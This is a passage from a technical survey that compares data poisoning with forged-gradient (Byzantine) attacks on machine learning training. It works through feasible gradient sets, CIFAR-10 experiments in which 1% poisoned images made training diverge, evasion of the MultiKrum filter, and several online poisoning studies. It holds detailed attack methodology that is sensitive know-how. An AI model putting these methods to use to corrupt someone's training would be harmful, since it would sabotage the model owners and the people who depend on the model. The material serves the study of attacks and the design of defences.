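Giving both attackers the same budget also has a drawback. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a poisoner could corrupt up to about 0.1% of the clients in a large system, against 0.01% for a forger, because poisoning doesn't require breaking into the device. An experiment with equal $\alpha$ isolates the effect of the message but leaves out the poisoner's possible tenfold advantage in the number of corrupted clients.

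### Which gradients can an example produce?

Once timing, knowledge and budget are equal, the attackers differ only in which vectors they can get into the aggregator. At the current weights $\theta_t$ these vectors form three nested sets:

$$\underbrace{\{\nabla_\theta L(h_{\theta_t}(x),y) : (x,y)\in\mathcal F\}}_{\text{feasible data}}\;\subseteq\;\underbrace{\{\nabla_\theta L(h_{\theta_t}(x),y) : \text{any } x, y\}}_{\text{any data}}\;\subseteq\;\underbrace{\mathbb R^d}_{\text{any vector}} .$$

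In the toy model at $\theta = 3$, answers between 0 and 5 give gradients from −2 to 3. If answers are unrestricted, they can produce any gradient, so "any data" and "any vector" are equivalent in this model. The range of feasible gradients also depends on $\theta$. At $\theta = 1$, the same answers between 0 and 5 give gradients from −4 to 1.

A gradient attacker can send every vector that a poisoned example could produce, so the best gradient attack is always at least as harmful as the best data poisoning. Experiments can only measure the gap between them, and may overestimate it because a poisoner's search can miss more harmful examples.

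For neural networks, a poisoner seems to have far less freedom than a gradient attacker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, while the convolutional network that Bouaziz and colleagues attacked has 1.6 million parameters. With its label fixed, one image can therefore produce only a set of gradients with at most 3,072 dimensions. Several images together can reach more, since their gradients are averaged, but it would take about 521 of them to have as many adjustable values as the network has parameters. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a batch with 521 poisoned images would be larger than the whole CIFAR-10 training set. But the poisoner only needs to change the model in a harmful way, which doesn't require matching every coordinate of a target gradient.

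The shape of the loss matters as well as the number of adjustable values. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* works out the reachable averages for two simple models with no limit on the inputs. In least-squares regression, poisoned data can average to any vector at all. In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the reachable averages fill only part of the space. If $w$ is the current weight vector, every average gradient $g$ from poisoned data satisfies

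$$w^\top g \;\ge\; -0.28 .$$

Since the learner moves against the gradient, poisoned data can shrink or reverse the existing weights with arbitrarily large updates, but can barely strengthen them. A gradient attacker does not have this limit.

Sometimes the learner can limit the gradient attacker in the same way. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies a system where each user keeps a personal model and the server keeps a common one. Users report the gradient of a penalty on the distance between the two, and the server ignores any report that no personal model could have produced. If the penalty is the squared distance, a personal model could produce any vector, so the check excludes nothing. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the unsquared distance, no honest gradient can be longer than $\lambda$, so the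 attacker has to stay within that length too.

Length turns out to matter a great deal when the attacker's share is small. Let $\bar g$ be the honest mean gradient and $p$ the average of the attacker's messages. To turn the overall average into the exact negative of $\bar g$, the attacker needs

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bar g + \alpha\, p = -\bar g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = -\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\bar g .$$

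At $\alpha = 0.01$ this is −199 times the honest mean. A gradient attacker simply sends it, and a plain average accepts it. A poisoner needs examples that produce such a gradient, and there may be a limit $C$ on how long any example's gradient can be. Even to reverse the direction of the average, by however little, it must overcome the honest share of the batch:

$$\alpha\, C > (1-\alpha)\,\lVert \bar g\rVert \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lVert \bar g\rVert < \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, C .$$

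Poisoned data that makes up 1% of the batch can reverse the average only when the honest mean is shorter than about $0.0101\,C$. This limit rises to $0.25\,C$ at 20% of the batch and $0.92\,C$ at 48%. Meeting it is not sufficient, because the poisoned gradient must also point in the right direction.

The mean of the honest gradients can be much shorter than the individual gradients, since they partly cancel. Near a minimum they cancel almost completely, so a nearly trained model may be easier to reverse than a new one. A learner can also cap the length of forged and genuine gradients alike by norm-bounding, a defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested. It shortens every update above a chosen length.

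### Separating the message from the timing

The four possible experiments described earlier combine two kinds of message (data or gradients) with two kinds of timing (one-shot or recomputed). Farhadkhani and colleagues define their attackers according to the usual pairing. Their data poisoner fabricates one dataset and then follows the protocol, while their gradient attacker may send a new vector at every iteration. Bouaziz and colleagues recompute both attacks, so timing can't explain a gap between them. Measuring the effect of timing requires comparing one-shot data with recomputed data.

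Estimating a mean is simple enough that all four cells can be filled in by hand. This example is made up for illustration and does not come from any of the papers. A learner estimates the mean $\mu$ of some numbers by gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, whose gradient is $\theta - z$. The attacker controls 5% of every batch, and any number it submits must lie within 10 of $\mu$. To keep the algebra short, suppose the honest numbers in each batch average exactly $\mu$, the estimate starts at $\mu$, and the learning rate $\eta$ is at most 1.

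Write $e_t = \theta_t - \mu$ for the error. If the attacker submits the number $z_t$, one step gives

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,e_t + \eta\,\alpha\,(z_t-\mu).$$

The new error is a weighted average of the old error and $\alpha(z_t - \mu)$. The latter is at most $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, so the error can never exceed 0.5. A one-shot attacker approaches that limit by submitting $\mu + 10$ every time. An attacker who can choose a new number at each step does no better, because the best choice is always $\mu + 10$.

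Now let the attacker send a vector $v$ (here a single number) instead of data:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \eta\,\big[(1-\alpha)\,e_t + \alpha\, v\big].$$

With $v = -1{,}000$ at every step, the error settles where the bracket is zero, at $0.05 \times 1{,}000 / 0.95 = 52.6$. This attacker also never looks at the model. It could hold the estimate at any distance $s$ from the true mean by sending $-19s$ at every step. Recomputing the vector would only make the estimate reach that distance sooner.

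| | One-shot | Recomputed at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Data within 10 of the true mean | Shift of at most 0.5 | Shift of at most 0.5 |
| Any vector | 52.6 with a constant −1,000; any shift with a suitable constant | Any shift, after a single step |

In this example, a gradient attack does more final damage than data poisoning because the attacker can choose any message; choosing when to send it adds nothing. Nearly all of the extra damage comes from being able to send larger gradients. A constant false gradient of −10, the strongest that a permitted number can produce when the estimate is correct, shifts the estimate by 0.526, hardly more than poisoned data does. The small difference arises because a poisoned number pulls less strongly as the estimate moves towards it, while a constant gradient keeps pulling equally hard.

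Timing doesn't matter here because the best poison is the same at every step, but fairly small changes to the learner are enough to make it matter. At a learning rate of 1.5, for example, each step overshoots, so an attacker who alternates between $\mu + 10$ and $\mu - 10$ can raise the error to 1.5, three times what a constant poison achieves.

A feasible set that moves with the model has a similar effect. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a security system that keeps a running average of normal traffic and accepts a new point only if it lies within a radius $r$ of the current average. The best attacker always places its point on the edge of the accepted region, a little further out each time as the average follows. If it supplies a fraction $\nu$ of the traffic, the expected shift approaches

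$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\; r .$$

For $\nu = 0.05$ and $r = 10$, the shift is 0.526, the same as for the constant false gradient of −10, because each new point stays exactly 10 away from the current average. A fixed point 10 away from the original average would shift it by only 0.5. Recomputing the point makes a negligible difference with 5% of the traffic, but with half the traffic it doubles the shift from 5 to 10. In a neural network, an example's gradient changes whenever the weights do, so the best poison may change from step to step even if the learner's rules about which images are valid stay the same.

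## What happens when both attacks are recomputed at every step?

Bouaziz and colleagues recomputed both attacks against the current model at every step, and ruined a neural network using valid images that made up 1% of each batch. None of the one-shot attacks described earlier had done this with a minority of the data. False gradients still did more damage, including ruining a learner that poisoned data could only slow down.

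The experiments pair each gradient attack with a data attack that tries to imitate it.

### Three harmful targets

As before, $g^a$ is the attacker's estimate of the honest average gradient. Let $p$ be the average of the gradients the attacker contributes. The attacker expects the whole batch to average

$$g^{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,g^a + \alpha\,p .$$

Two of the targets concern the angle between $g^{\text{mix}}$ and $g^a$. The cosine of that angle is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

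Gradient Ascent aims for a cosine of −1, so that the learner climbs the loss. Orthogonal Gradient aims for 0, so that the learner moves sideways and makes no progress. Little is Enough adapts the attack of Baruch and colleagues. It sends the estimated honest average, shifted in every coordinate by a multiple $z$ of that coordinate's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$p = g^a - z\,\sigma .$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, with $g^a = (1, 0)$, $\sigma = (0.5, 2)$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. For each target, the table gives a false gradient and the quantity that a data poisoner minimises instead. In that quantity, $p$ now stands for the average gradient of the poisoner's examples.

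| Target | False gradient | Resulting average | Data poisoner minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Ascent | (−9, 0) | (−1, 0) | $\cos(g^{\text{mix}}, g^a)$ |
| Orthogonal Gradient | (−4, 3) | (0, 0.6) | $\cos(g^{\text{mix}}, g^a)^2$ |
| Little is Enough, $z = 1$ | (0.5, −2) | (0.9, −0.4) | $\lVert p - (g^a - z\sigma)\rVert^2$ |

Baruch and colleagues kept $z$ small so that the false message would look normal. Bouaziz and colleagues instead pick the $z$ that moves the aggregator's output furthest from its value without the attack. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) uses a similar tuned version, with a line search for the multiple. MultiKrum limits how large a useful $z$ can be, because its filter drops messages that stray too far. A plain average has no filter, so its output moves by exactly $\alpha z \sigma$. This grows with $z$ without bound, so the published formula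 has no maximum unless the experimenter caps $z$, and the "Little is Enough" attack may involve a large change to the message.

### Turning a gradient back into an example

To imitate a target gradient with data, the poisoner uses gradient inversion, the search technique borrowed from privacy research. It relies on the fact that a gradient can reveal the data behind it. Consider one layer of a network that computes $a = Wx + c$ from an input $x$. If $\delta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $a$, then

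$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta\, x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = \delta .$$

An eavesdropper who sees both can recover $x$ by dividing a row of the first by the matching entry of the second, provided that entry isn't zero.

Averaging over several examples mixes their contributions and makes this harder. According to Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, in *SPEAR*, earlier attacks by an eavesdropper who follows the protocol could reconstruct a single example exactly but larger batches only approximately; their own method recovers whole batches. When no formula gives the answer, the eavesdropper can search for it, adjusting made-up examples $S$ until their combined gradient resembles the one it intercepted:

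$$\max_{S}\; \text{Sim}\big(g^{\text{target}},\, \text{Agg}(G(S))\big),$$

where $G(S)$ is the set of gradients that the examples in $S$ produce and Sim is some measure of similarity.

The layer above helps explain why a poisoner's invented target, unlike an intercepted gradient, may match no example. Every row of $\delta x^\top$ is a multiple of the same vector $x$, so no single example can give $W$ a gradient with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). An average over $k$ examples combines at most $k$ matrices of the form $\delta x^\top$. A layer of this kind holds about 1.5 million of the 1.6 million parameters in the convolutional network that Bouaziz and colleagues attacked, so a target invented without regard to this structure will rarely match any small set of images exactly.

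*Witches' Brew* also matched gradients, but its target was the gradient of a real image paired with a wrong label, so at least one input could produce it. Here there may be no such input, and the poisoner has to use the nearest gradient it can find. Experiments are needed to show whether that gradient is harmful enough.

### A problem small enough to search exhaustively

Bouaziz and colleagues began with a task that needs no gradient inversion. Each input is a point in a unit square divided into quarters, and diagonally opposite quarters share a label, a pattern known as XOR (exclusive or). They trained a small network on 1,000 points, then took one more training step with copies of a mislabelled point making up a share $\alpha$ of the data. They tried each point on a grid as the mislabelled point and measured the resulting accuracy.

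At $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst point brought the network close to random guessing in a single step. At $\alpha = 0.005$, one step was not enough, but several would be, according to the paper.

The test favors the attacker because the network had already been trained, and at that stage honest gradients tend to be small enough for a modest amount of poison to outweigh them. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Naturally Makes Data Poisons* (Bouaziz, El Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also acknowledges that with two inputs and two classes, flipping a label can have an exaggerated effect on the model. Image classification is a more demanding test.

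### The image experiments

For the main experiments, they divided CIFAR-10 into training, validation and auxiliary parts and gave the attacker only the auxiliary part. Most of the results are for a small network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. They also attacked ViT-tiny, a small vision transformer that cuts an image into patches (here 8 by 8 pixels) and processes them as a sequence.

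Each model trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. The convolutional network trained using SGD with a plain average, Adam with a plain average, or SGD with MultiKrum. The attacker added its messages to each honest batch so that they made up 1% to 48% of the total. Every setting had four runs, each with its own initial weights, starting points for the poison and division of the data.

The learning rate stayed fixed at the value that gave the best accuracy without an attack. This may have helped the attacker, because El Mhamdi and colleagues' MNIST experiments, described earlier, showed that a lower rate can let a learner survive an attack that would otherwise ruin it.

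### False gradients against a plain average

Under a plain average, all three false gradients left the convolutional network's accuracy at about the 10% expected from guessing. It was between 9.8% and 10.3% with either SGD or Adam, at every contamination rate from 1% upwards.

These figures are the best validation accuracy in each run, so the network was no better than guessing at the end of any epoch, and the learner had no useful earlier version to restore. The attacker saw no honest gradients, so estimating them from auxiliary data was evidently good enough.

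### Poisoned data against SGD

The three data attacks had very different effects on SGD with a plain average. At $\alpha = 0.01$, images imitating Gradient Ascent or Orthogonal Gradient slowed training slightly at most. Images imitating Little is Enough made three of the four runs diverge, as the updates drove the model away from any useful solution. Each of those images was a valid 8-bit picture with one of the ten existing labels.

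This is the main evidence for the claim in Bouaziz and colleagues' abstract that as little as 1% of poisoned points can reduce a network to random-level performance. The fourth run did not diverge, so the attack can fail even when the attacker knows all the weights. Its success rate is also very uncertain, because an exact 95% confidence interval for three successes in four runs extends from 19% to 99%. With more poison, accuracy rose more slowly or collapsed earlier.

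The formulas suggest why the first two attacks behaved so similarly. Write $c$ for the cosine between $g^{\text{mix}}$ and $g^a$. The Gradient Ascent poisoner reduces $c$ and the Orthogonal Gradient poisoner reduces $c^2$, whose slope is

$$\nabla (c^2) = 2c\,\nabla c .$$

While $c$ is positive, the two slopes point the same way, so both searches change the images in the same direction. The directions differ only after the poison has rotated the average by 90 degrees. This is very hard when the poison makes up 1% of the batch, given the limit on gradient length worked out earlier.

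The Little is Enough objective differs in that it specifies a length as well as a direction, and the length can be very large when gradients are simply averaged. The search may therefore have favoured images with huge gradients, and a few huge steps can make SGD diverge. The direction also matters, because subtracting $z\sigma$ from the gradient pushes every parameter upwards at once, whether or not that is the steepest way to raise the loss. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits what happened when they changed the optimiser.

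### Poisoned data against Adam

The numerical comparison is clearest for Adam, because the same measure is available for both attacks. Without an attack, the convolutional network's validation accuracy peaked at 67.1% in epoch 4. The table shows its best accuracy under each attack, with the epoch in brackets for poisoned data.

| $\alpha$ | Gradient Ascent: false gradients | Gradient Ascent: data | Orthogonal Gradient: false gradients | Orthogonal Gradient: data | Little is Enough: false gradients | Little is Enough: data |
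|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0% | 66.4% (5) | 9.9% | 66.4% (5) | 10.2% | 66.3% (6) |
| 0.05 | 9.8% | 66.5% (7) | 9.9% | 65.3% (7) | 10.3% | 66.3% (7) |
| 0.10 | 10.0% | 63.6% (19) | 10.1% | 63.9% (14) | 10.1% | 65.7% (10) |
| 0.20 | 10.0% | 61.2% (34) | 10.1% | 62.5% (17) | 10.2% | 62.1% (22) |

Poisoned data slowed the learner more than it reduced its accuracy. The worst case, Gradient Ascent at 20% of the batch, is the slow-down attack mentioned at the start. Such a delay could be expensive for a large model, but false gradients did much more damage with a twentieth of the budget.

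Bouaziz and colleagues attribute Adam's resistance to the way it normalises gradients, which stops training from diverging as abruptly as it can with SGD. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $u$ of recent gradients and a running average $q$ of their squares, and takes a step of $-\eta\, u/\sqrt q$. With the usual settings, $u$ keeps 90% of its old value at each step and $q$ keeps 99.9%.

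Suppose the gradient has been 1 for a long time, so that $u = q = 1$, and then poison changes one batch's average gradient to −100. SGD moves the parameter $100\eta$ the wrong way. With Adam, $u$ falls to −9.1 and $q$ rises to 11, so the parameter moves only $2.7\eta$ the wrong way. But $q$ recovers far more slowly than $u$. Once the gradients have returned to normal, each honest step is only about $0.3\eta$ long, and the steps remain too short for hundreds of iterations. With Adam, one extreme batch therefore does little direct harm but slows later training.

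Normalisation can't protect the learner from an attacker who keeps this up. If the gradient averages −100 in every batch, $u$ settles at −100 and $\sqrt q$ at 100, so Adam takes a full-length step in the wrong direction every time. False gradients can do this at any contamination rate, but the poisoned images apparently could not, at least up to 20% of the batch.

### Can a robust aggregator stop either attack?

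When MultiKrum was set to tolerate 10% contamination, the outcome depended on the target. In the next table, the accuracies are for false gradients and the percentages kept are for poisoned images, averaged over all runs and epochs.

| $\alpha$ | Gradient Ascent: accuracy | Gradient Ascent: images kept | Orthogonal Gradient: accuracy | Orthogonal Gradient: images kept | Little is Enough: accuracy | Little is Enough: images kept |
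|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 0% | 65.1% | 0% | 41.7% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 63.2% | 0.02% | 65.3% | 0.03% | 15.0% | 91% |
| 0.10 | 33.7% | 0.2% | 65.9% | 18% | 10.4% | 97% |
| 0.20 | 10.1% | 91% | 10.0% | 85% | 9.9% | 87% |

Below the 10% limit, MultiKrum blocked Gradient Ascent and Orthogonal Gradient, both as false gradients and as poisoned images. It did not block Little is Enough in either form. The false gradients from this attack cut accuracy to 41.7% when they made up 1% of the messages and to 15.0% at 5%. Its poisoned images also cut accuracy drastically at 5%.

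MultiKrum hardly filtered out the Little is Enough images while they were within the limit. At this setting it discards slightly more than a tenth of each batch, so a message picked at random would survive a little less than 90% of the time. These images survived at least that often.

At 20% contamination, even a perfect filter that discards a tenth of the batch would leave nearly half the poisoned images in place. The actual filter kept between 85% and 91% of them, so most of the images it discarded were clean.

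However, Bouaziz and colleagues point out that attacks that often got past the filter did not always succeed, and that MultiKrum made the model more robust overall while slightly reducing its accuracy. This is to be expected if the filter keeps only images that resemble the honest ones, since the gradient of such an image can do only limited harm at each step.

The harm an attacker can still do depends on how widely the honest gradients vary. The bounds that Bareilles and colleagues prove imply that when 10 of 100 messages come from attackers and MultiKrum keeps 90, its worst-case squared error is between 0.5 and 2.6 times the variance of the honest messages. Each message in these experiments is the gradient of a single image, which varies far more than an average over a worker's whole batch would. The guarantee is therefore loose, and an attacker within the tolerated share may be able to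 push the average a long way.

### Tighter limits on the images

In one experiment, Bouaziz and colleagues changed only which images the attacker could submit. They used Little is Enough against SGD with a plain average, and compared three feasible sets:

- arrays of any real numbers in the shape of an image
- valid 8-bit images
- valid images very close to a real image in the auxiliary dataset

The attack became less effective with each restriction. The timing, the attacker's knowledge and the target stayed the same, which suggests that the range of permitted messages itself affects the damage. It also suggests that the 1% result depends partly on letting the attacker submit pictures that look nothing like photographs.

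The paper doesn't make clear how tight the last restriction was. It limits the sum of all changes to an image to 32/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that allows 32 brightness levels of change spread over 3,072 values, which is almost none. Researchers more often apply a limit of this size to each value separately, so the notation may be a mistake. Either way, the restriction applies to the image and not to its label, so the attacker may still have been able to submit a nearly unaltered photograph with the wrong label.

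These comparisons use the accuracy at the end of training. Early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that scored best on validation data, reduced the damage. The main results for poisoned data already include early stopping, because Bouaziz and colleagues tested each model with its best validation weights. A run that learns for a while and then diverges may therefore leave a usable model if the validation data are clean, but false gradients left no usable model when the learner took a plain average of the gradients.

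### A different result on the transformer

The vision transformer was also vulnerable to poisoned data, but less so, and only at higher contamination rates. The attacks' order of effectiveness was reversed. Little is Enough only slowed training, while Gradient Ascent and Orthogonal Gradient made the model useless once the attacker's share was large enough.

This result qualifies the finding about Adam. Poisoned data failed to ruin the convolutional network under Adam, but it did ruin the transformer, which Bouaziz and colleagues also trained with Adam because practitioners nearly always train such models with optimisers of that type. No single target is best for every learner, so a defence that withstands Little is Enough may still fail against the others.

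### What the comparison isolates

In the Gradient Ascent attacks on the Adam learner at $\alpha = 0.2$, false gradients held accuracy at 10.0%, while poisoned images left it at 61.2%. Both attackers had the same timing, knowledge and budget under the shared threat model, so the 51-point gap comes from requiring one of them to send images.

That requirement may not account for the whole gap. The search may miss images that would do more harm, and imitating a gradient attack may not be the most damaging way to use poisoned data. The 51 points therefore measure the gap between these two methods, and the gap between the best possible attacks could be smaller. Bouaziz and colleagues suggest looking for stronger methods that don't start from gradient attacks. Their search also takes a lot of computation, because the attacker must solve a new optimisation problem at every training step, and this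 kept them from trying larger models and datasets.

The experiments provide less evidence about the value of recomputing. Bouaziz and colleagues expected that giving both attackers equal access to the model would make them much closer in destructive power. Poisoned data did do far more damage here than in earlier work, but the one-shot results come from other papers, and neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a one-shot control.

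Without that control, several explanations remain open. Unlike Lu and colleagues' one-shot attacker, for example, the attacker here chose its own labels, read the weights, had a guaranteed place in every batch and could submit far more distinct images during training. Any of these advantages might have contributed to the divergence at 1%.

Relaxing the four assumptions listed earlier, which Bouaziz and colleagues leave to later work, would distinguish between some of these explanations. The researchers suggest that an attacker who can't read the weights could work from a substitute model, and that stricter feasible sets could require images that pass a human check. The 2024 version of the paper reports that the size of the auxiliary dataset mattered little once it was large enough, but the data always came from the same source as the training set. Limiting how many times the attacker may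 create new poison would supply the missing control if the limit were one.

The closest experiment is in *Let the Neurons Die*, which used gradient inversion to make poison in advance. The attacker put its own copy of a network into a damaged state, computed that network's gradients for each digit in MNIST, and searched for images whose gradients pointed in the same direction. It then added 200 of these images, all with the same label, to 60,000 genuine ones. The learner shuffled all the images and trained a new network from its own random start.

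After five epochs, accuracy was about 86–88% in most cases, against 96% without poison. That is a large effect for a third of one percent of the data, but accuracy was still far above chance. A network would lose roughly nine or ten points if it stopped recognising one digit, so the damage may not have been general. Some networks recovered within the five epochs, including those that received 2,000 images spread over all ten labels. Each condition had only one run, on an easier dataset and with a different network and optimiser. The experiment shows that inverted gradients can still do harm when the attacker fixes its poison in advance, but not how much of the damage on CIFAR-10 would have remained.

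## How much does recomputing the attack add by itself?

Measuring what recomputing adds requires comparing two data poisoners who differ only in when they choose their poison. The CIFAR-10 experiments had no such pair. The studies that come closest mostly attack small linear models, where much of the advantage credited to recomputing has other causes, such as knowing which data will arrive, planning ahead or submitting more poison.

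The model at any step depends only on its initial weights, the learning rule and the examples it has received so far, in order. An attacker who knew all of these in advance could simulate the whole run and choose the poison for every step before training began. This attacker would learn nothing new by watching the real model. Recomputing therefore helps only when the attacker can't predict the run, or when planning the whole attack at once is too hard to compute.

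### Knowing the order of the data

In online learning, the learner updates the model on each example as it arrives. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, attacked linear classifiers that learn this way. Their attacker knows the entire stream in advance, including the order, and alters at most $K$ examples before the learner sees any of them. Because the attacker doesn't respond to anything during training, this is a one-shot attack by the definitions used here, although Bose and colleagues cite the work as evidence that attackers who respond during training are stronger.

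The attacker's advantage is that it can calculate what each change does to the final weights $w_T$. Let $J_s$ be the matrix of slopes of $w_{s+1}$ with respect to $w_s$, and $B_i$ the matrix of slopes of $w_{i+1}$ with respect to the example $x_i$. If $F$ is the attacker's objective, altering $x_i$ changes it at the rate

$$\nabla F(w_T)^\top\, J_{T-1}\, J_{T-2}\cdots J_{i+1}\, B_i ,$$

where the product of the $J$ matrices carries the change through every later update.

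Wang and Chaudhuri compared order-aware attacks with one that ignored the order of the stream. That attack generated $K$ points with Biggio and colleagues' method, which assumes the learner trains on the whole dataset at once, and inserted them at random positions in the stream. On handwritten digits, pictures of footwear and spam emails, the best order-aware attack did more damage than both this attack and simple label flipping.

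When only the final classifier mattered, the best places for the poison depended on the learning rate. The attacks concentrated on the end of the stream if the rate stayed constant or fell slowly, and on the start if it fell quickly. The earlier mean-estimation example shows why. A number's weight in the final estimate is the learning rate at its step, multiplied by the fraction of the estimate kept at each later step. Over 400 steps at a constant rate of 0.1, the last number has a weight of 0.1, and one 50 steps earlier has a weight of about 0.0005. If the rate at step $t$ is $0.25/t$, the first number has a weight of about 0.06 and the last has a weight of 0.0006.

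An attacker who places poison at random therefore wastes most of it. The experiment measures the value of knowing the order and of using a method suited to the learner, but neither attacker gets any feedback.

### Reacting without planning

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) did give the attacker feedback. The attacker sees the current model and every example so far, but doesn't know the future examples or the distribution they come from. It can change each example as it arrives. Each step carries two penalties, one for how far the model is from the attacker's target and one for how much the attacker altered the example.

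In their synthetic test, the learner tracks the centres of two clusters on a line. Clean data pull the centres from −2 and 2 towards the true values of −1 and 1, while the attacker wants them at −3 and 3. The table gives each attacker's total cost over 500 steps, with later steps counting for less. A lower cost means a better attack.

| Attacker | When it chooses its changes | How far it looks ahead | Total cost |
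|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,643 |
| Greedy | Every step | Not at all | 3,372 |
| Replanning | Every step | 100 steps, on simulated data | 1,265 |
| Learned policy | Every step, by a rule learned beforehand | Long-term cost, through training | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant | Can fix them all in advance | The whole run, on the real data | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker recomputes its poison at every step, yet it achieves only 11% of the clairvoyant attacker's reduction in cost, so responding to the current model is not enough here. The successful attackers made large, high-cost changes early on to move the centres quickly, and then needed only small ones to hold them in place. The greedy attacker never made those large early changes because it counted only the immediate benefit.

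The clairvoyant attacker has the lowest cost in the table, and it is the only one that could write down every change before the first step. Because its foreknowledge is unrealistic, the table also needs a one-shot attacker that plans once on simulated data and never revises the plan. The replanning attacker had to guess the future and still came within 1% of the clairvoyant one, so surprises in the data can't have mattered much, and a plan made once might have done almost as well.

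The results on ten real datasets were similar. Greedy attacks were barely better than no attack, and replanning matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven datasets where it could look 80 steps ahead.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the data distribution. Suppose its estimate differs from the true distribution by a total of $\varepsilon$, each step costs at most $C_{\max}$, and the attacker discounts each further step by a factor $\gamma$. The loss is then at most

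$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$, which already limits the total cost to $100\,C_{\max}$. The bound improves on that only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01, so the evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the future comes mainly from the experiments.

### Responding to the example or to the model

The closest thing to a controlled test of timing is by Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*. Their attackers change only the labels, and start after the learner has already fitted clean data. If $y$ is the correct answer and $y^*$ the answer the attacker wants, the learner receives

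$$y^\dagger = (1-a)\,y + a\,y^* .$$

A constant attacker uses simulations to choose one value of $a$ for the whole run. A greedy attacker chooses a new $a$ at every step, after seeing the model and the incoming data. Both are penalized for the model's distance from the target and for the size of their changes, and $C$ sets the weight of the second penalty.

The constant attacker had the highest cost against all three learners (a linear model, a simple nonlinear model and a small neural network). The greedy attacker did almost as well as a clairvoyant one on the two simpler learners. The clairvoyant attack was too hard to compute for the neural network.

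Greedy attacks succeeded here and failed in the previous study because the two studies use "greedy" for different methods. Margiotta and colleagues let the greedy attacker multiply the benefit at the next step by a tuned weight. In their linear experiments this weight was about 50, roughly the number of steps for which a change to the model persists, so their greedy attacker does plan ahead, though crudely.

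The constant attacker has two handicaps, since it sees neither the model nor the example. In the linear case, the paper's formulas make it possible to separate them. With one example per step, $C = 1$ and a small learning rate, the best constant attack moves the learner half of the way to the target. The greedy attack moves it three quarters of the way, at half the cost per step. Once the learner has settled, the greedy attacker's choice averages out to

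$$a = \frac{(1-d)\,s}{C} = 0.25\,s ,$$

where $d = 0.75$ is how far the learner has moved, and $s$ is the squared gap between $y$ and $y^*$ on this example, divided by its average over all examples.

This rule depends on the example but no longer on the model. An attacker could write it down beforehand and apply it to every example, and the learner would reach the same result on average. A one-shot attacker can use such a rule too, because anyone who poisons an existing dataset can read its examples. In this simple case, then, watching the model adds almost nothing to the final damage, though it may help the attacker cause that damage faster.

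These attackers could alter every label. According to the formulas, limiting them to a share $\rho$ of a large batch in effect multiplies the penalty on each change by $1/\rho$, which is 100 when $\rho$ is 1%.

### Preparing the model for a single batch

An attacker who can act repeatedly might also save its damage for one moment. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, assume that someone monitors the model's accuracy and would stop training if it began to fall. The attacker therefore wants to ruin the model in one update. Let $L_{\text{val}}$ be the loss on a separate validation sample, $L_{\text{trig}}$ the loss on the batch used for that update (the trigger batch), and $\beta$ the learning rate. The update changes the validation loss to approximately

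$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{T+1}) \approx L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T) - \beta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)^\top\, \nabla L_{\text{trig}}(\theta_T).$$

The update does harm when the two gradients point in opposing directions. An ordinary poisoner can influence this only by altering the images in the trigger batch. Pang and colleagues add an earlier "accumulative" phase that works on $\theta_T$. At each step, the attacker slightly alters the training images so that the update keeps the model accurate but makes the two gradients more opposed. The attacker then submits the trigger batch.

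The test used a ResNet-18 that had reached 83.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 40 epochs of clean training. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the single trigger update removed. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Largest change to a pixel | Poisoned trigger alone | After the accumulative phase | Same, with the trigger improved throughout that phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
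| 16/255 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |

Even a clean trigger batch lowered accuracy by 4.0 points after the accumulative phase, although it raised accuracy by 0.7 points on its own. In these runs, the attacker altered every image in each poisoned batch. In a separate set of runs with the improved trigger, the drop shrank from 12.0 to 6.2 points when the attacker could alter only a tenth of the images in each poisoned batch.

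The lowest accuracy in the table was 70%, far above chance. The paper's headline result, a fall in accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% in one update, comes from its federated experiments, in which the attacker altered gradients. With the same cap on gradient length, the strongest ordinary trigger left accuracy at about 70%. On MNIST, also in the federated setting and with capped gradients, one update after 200 accumulative steps left accuracy at 22.5%, compared with 89.2% for the strongest ordinary trigger.

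The accumulative phase makes the attack more damaging, but the attacker also poisons many more batches during it. A fairer baseline would alter the same number of batches using poison prepared against the model as it was at the start of the phase. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the extra damage comes from recomputing the attack, planning for a later step, or using more poison.

### A ceiling on every recomputing attacker

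The bounds that Bose and colleagues derive cover every possible attack, so they can also limit what recomputing could add.

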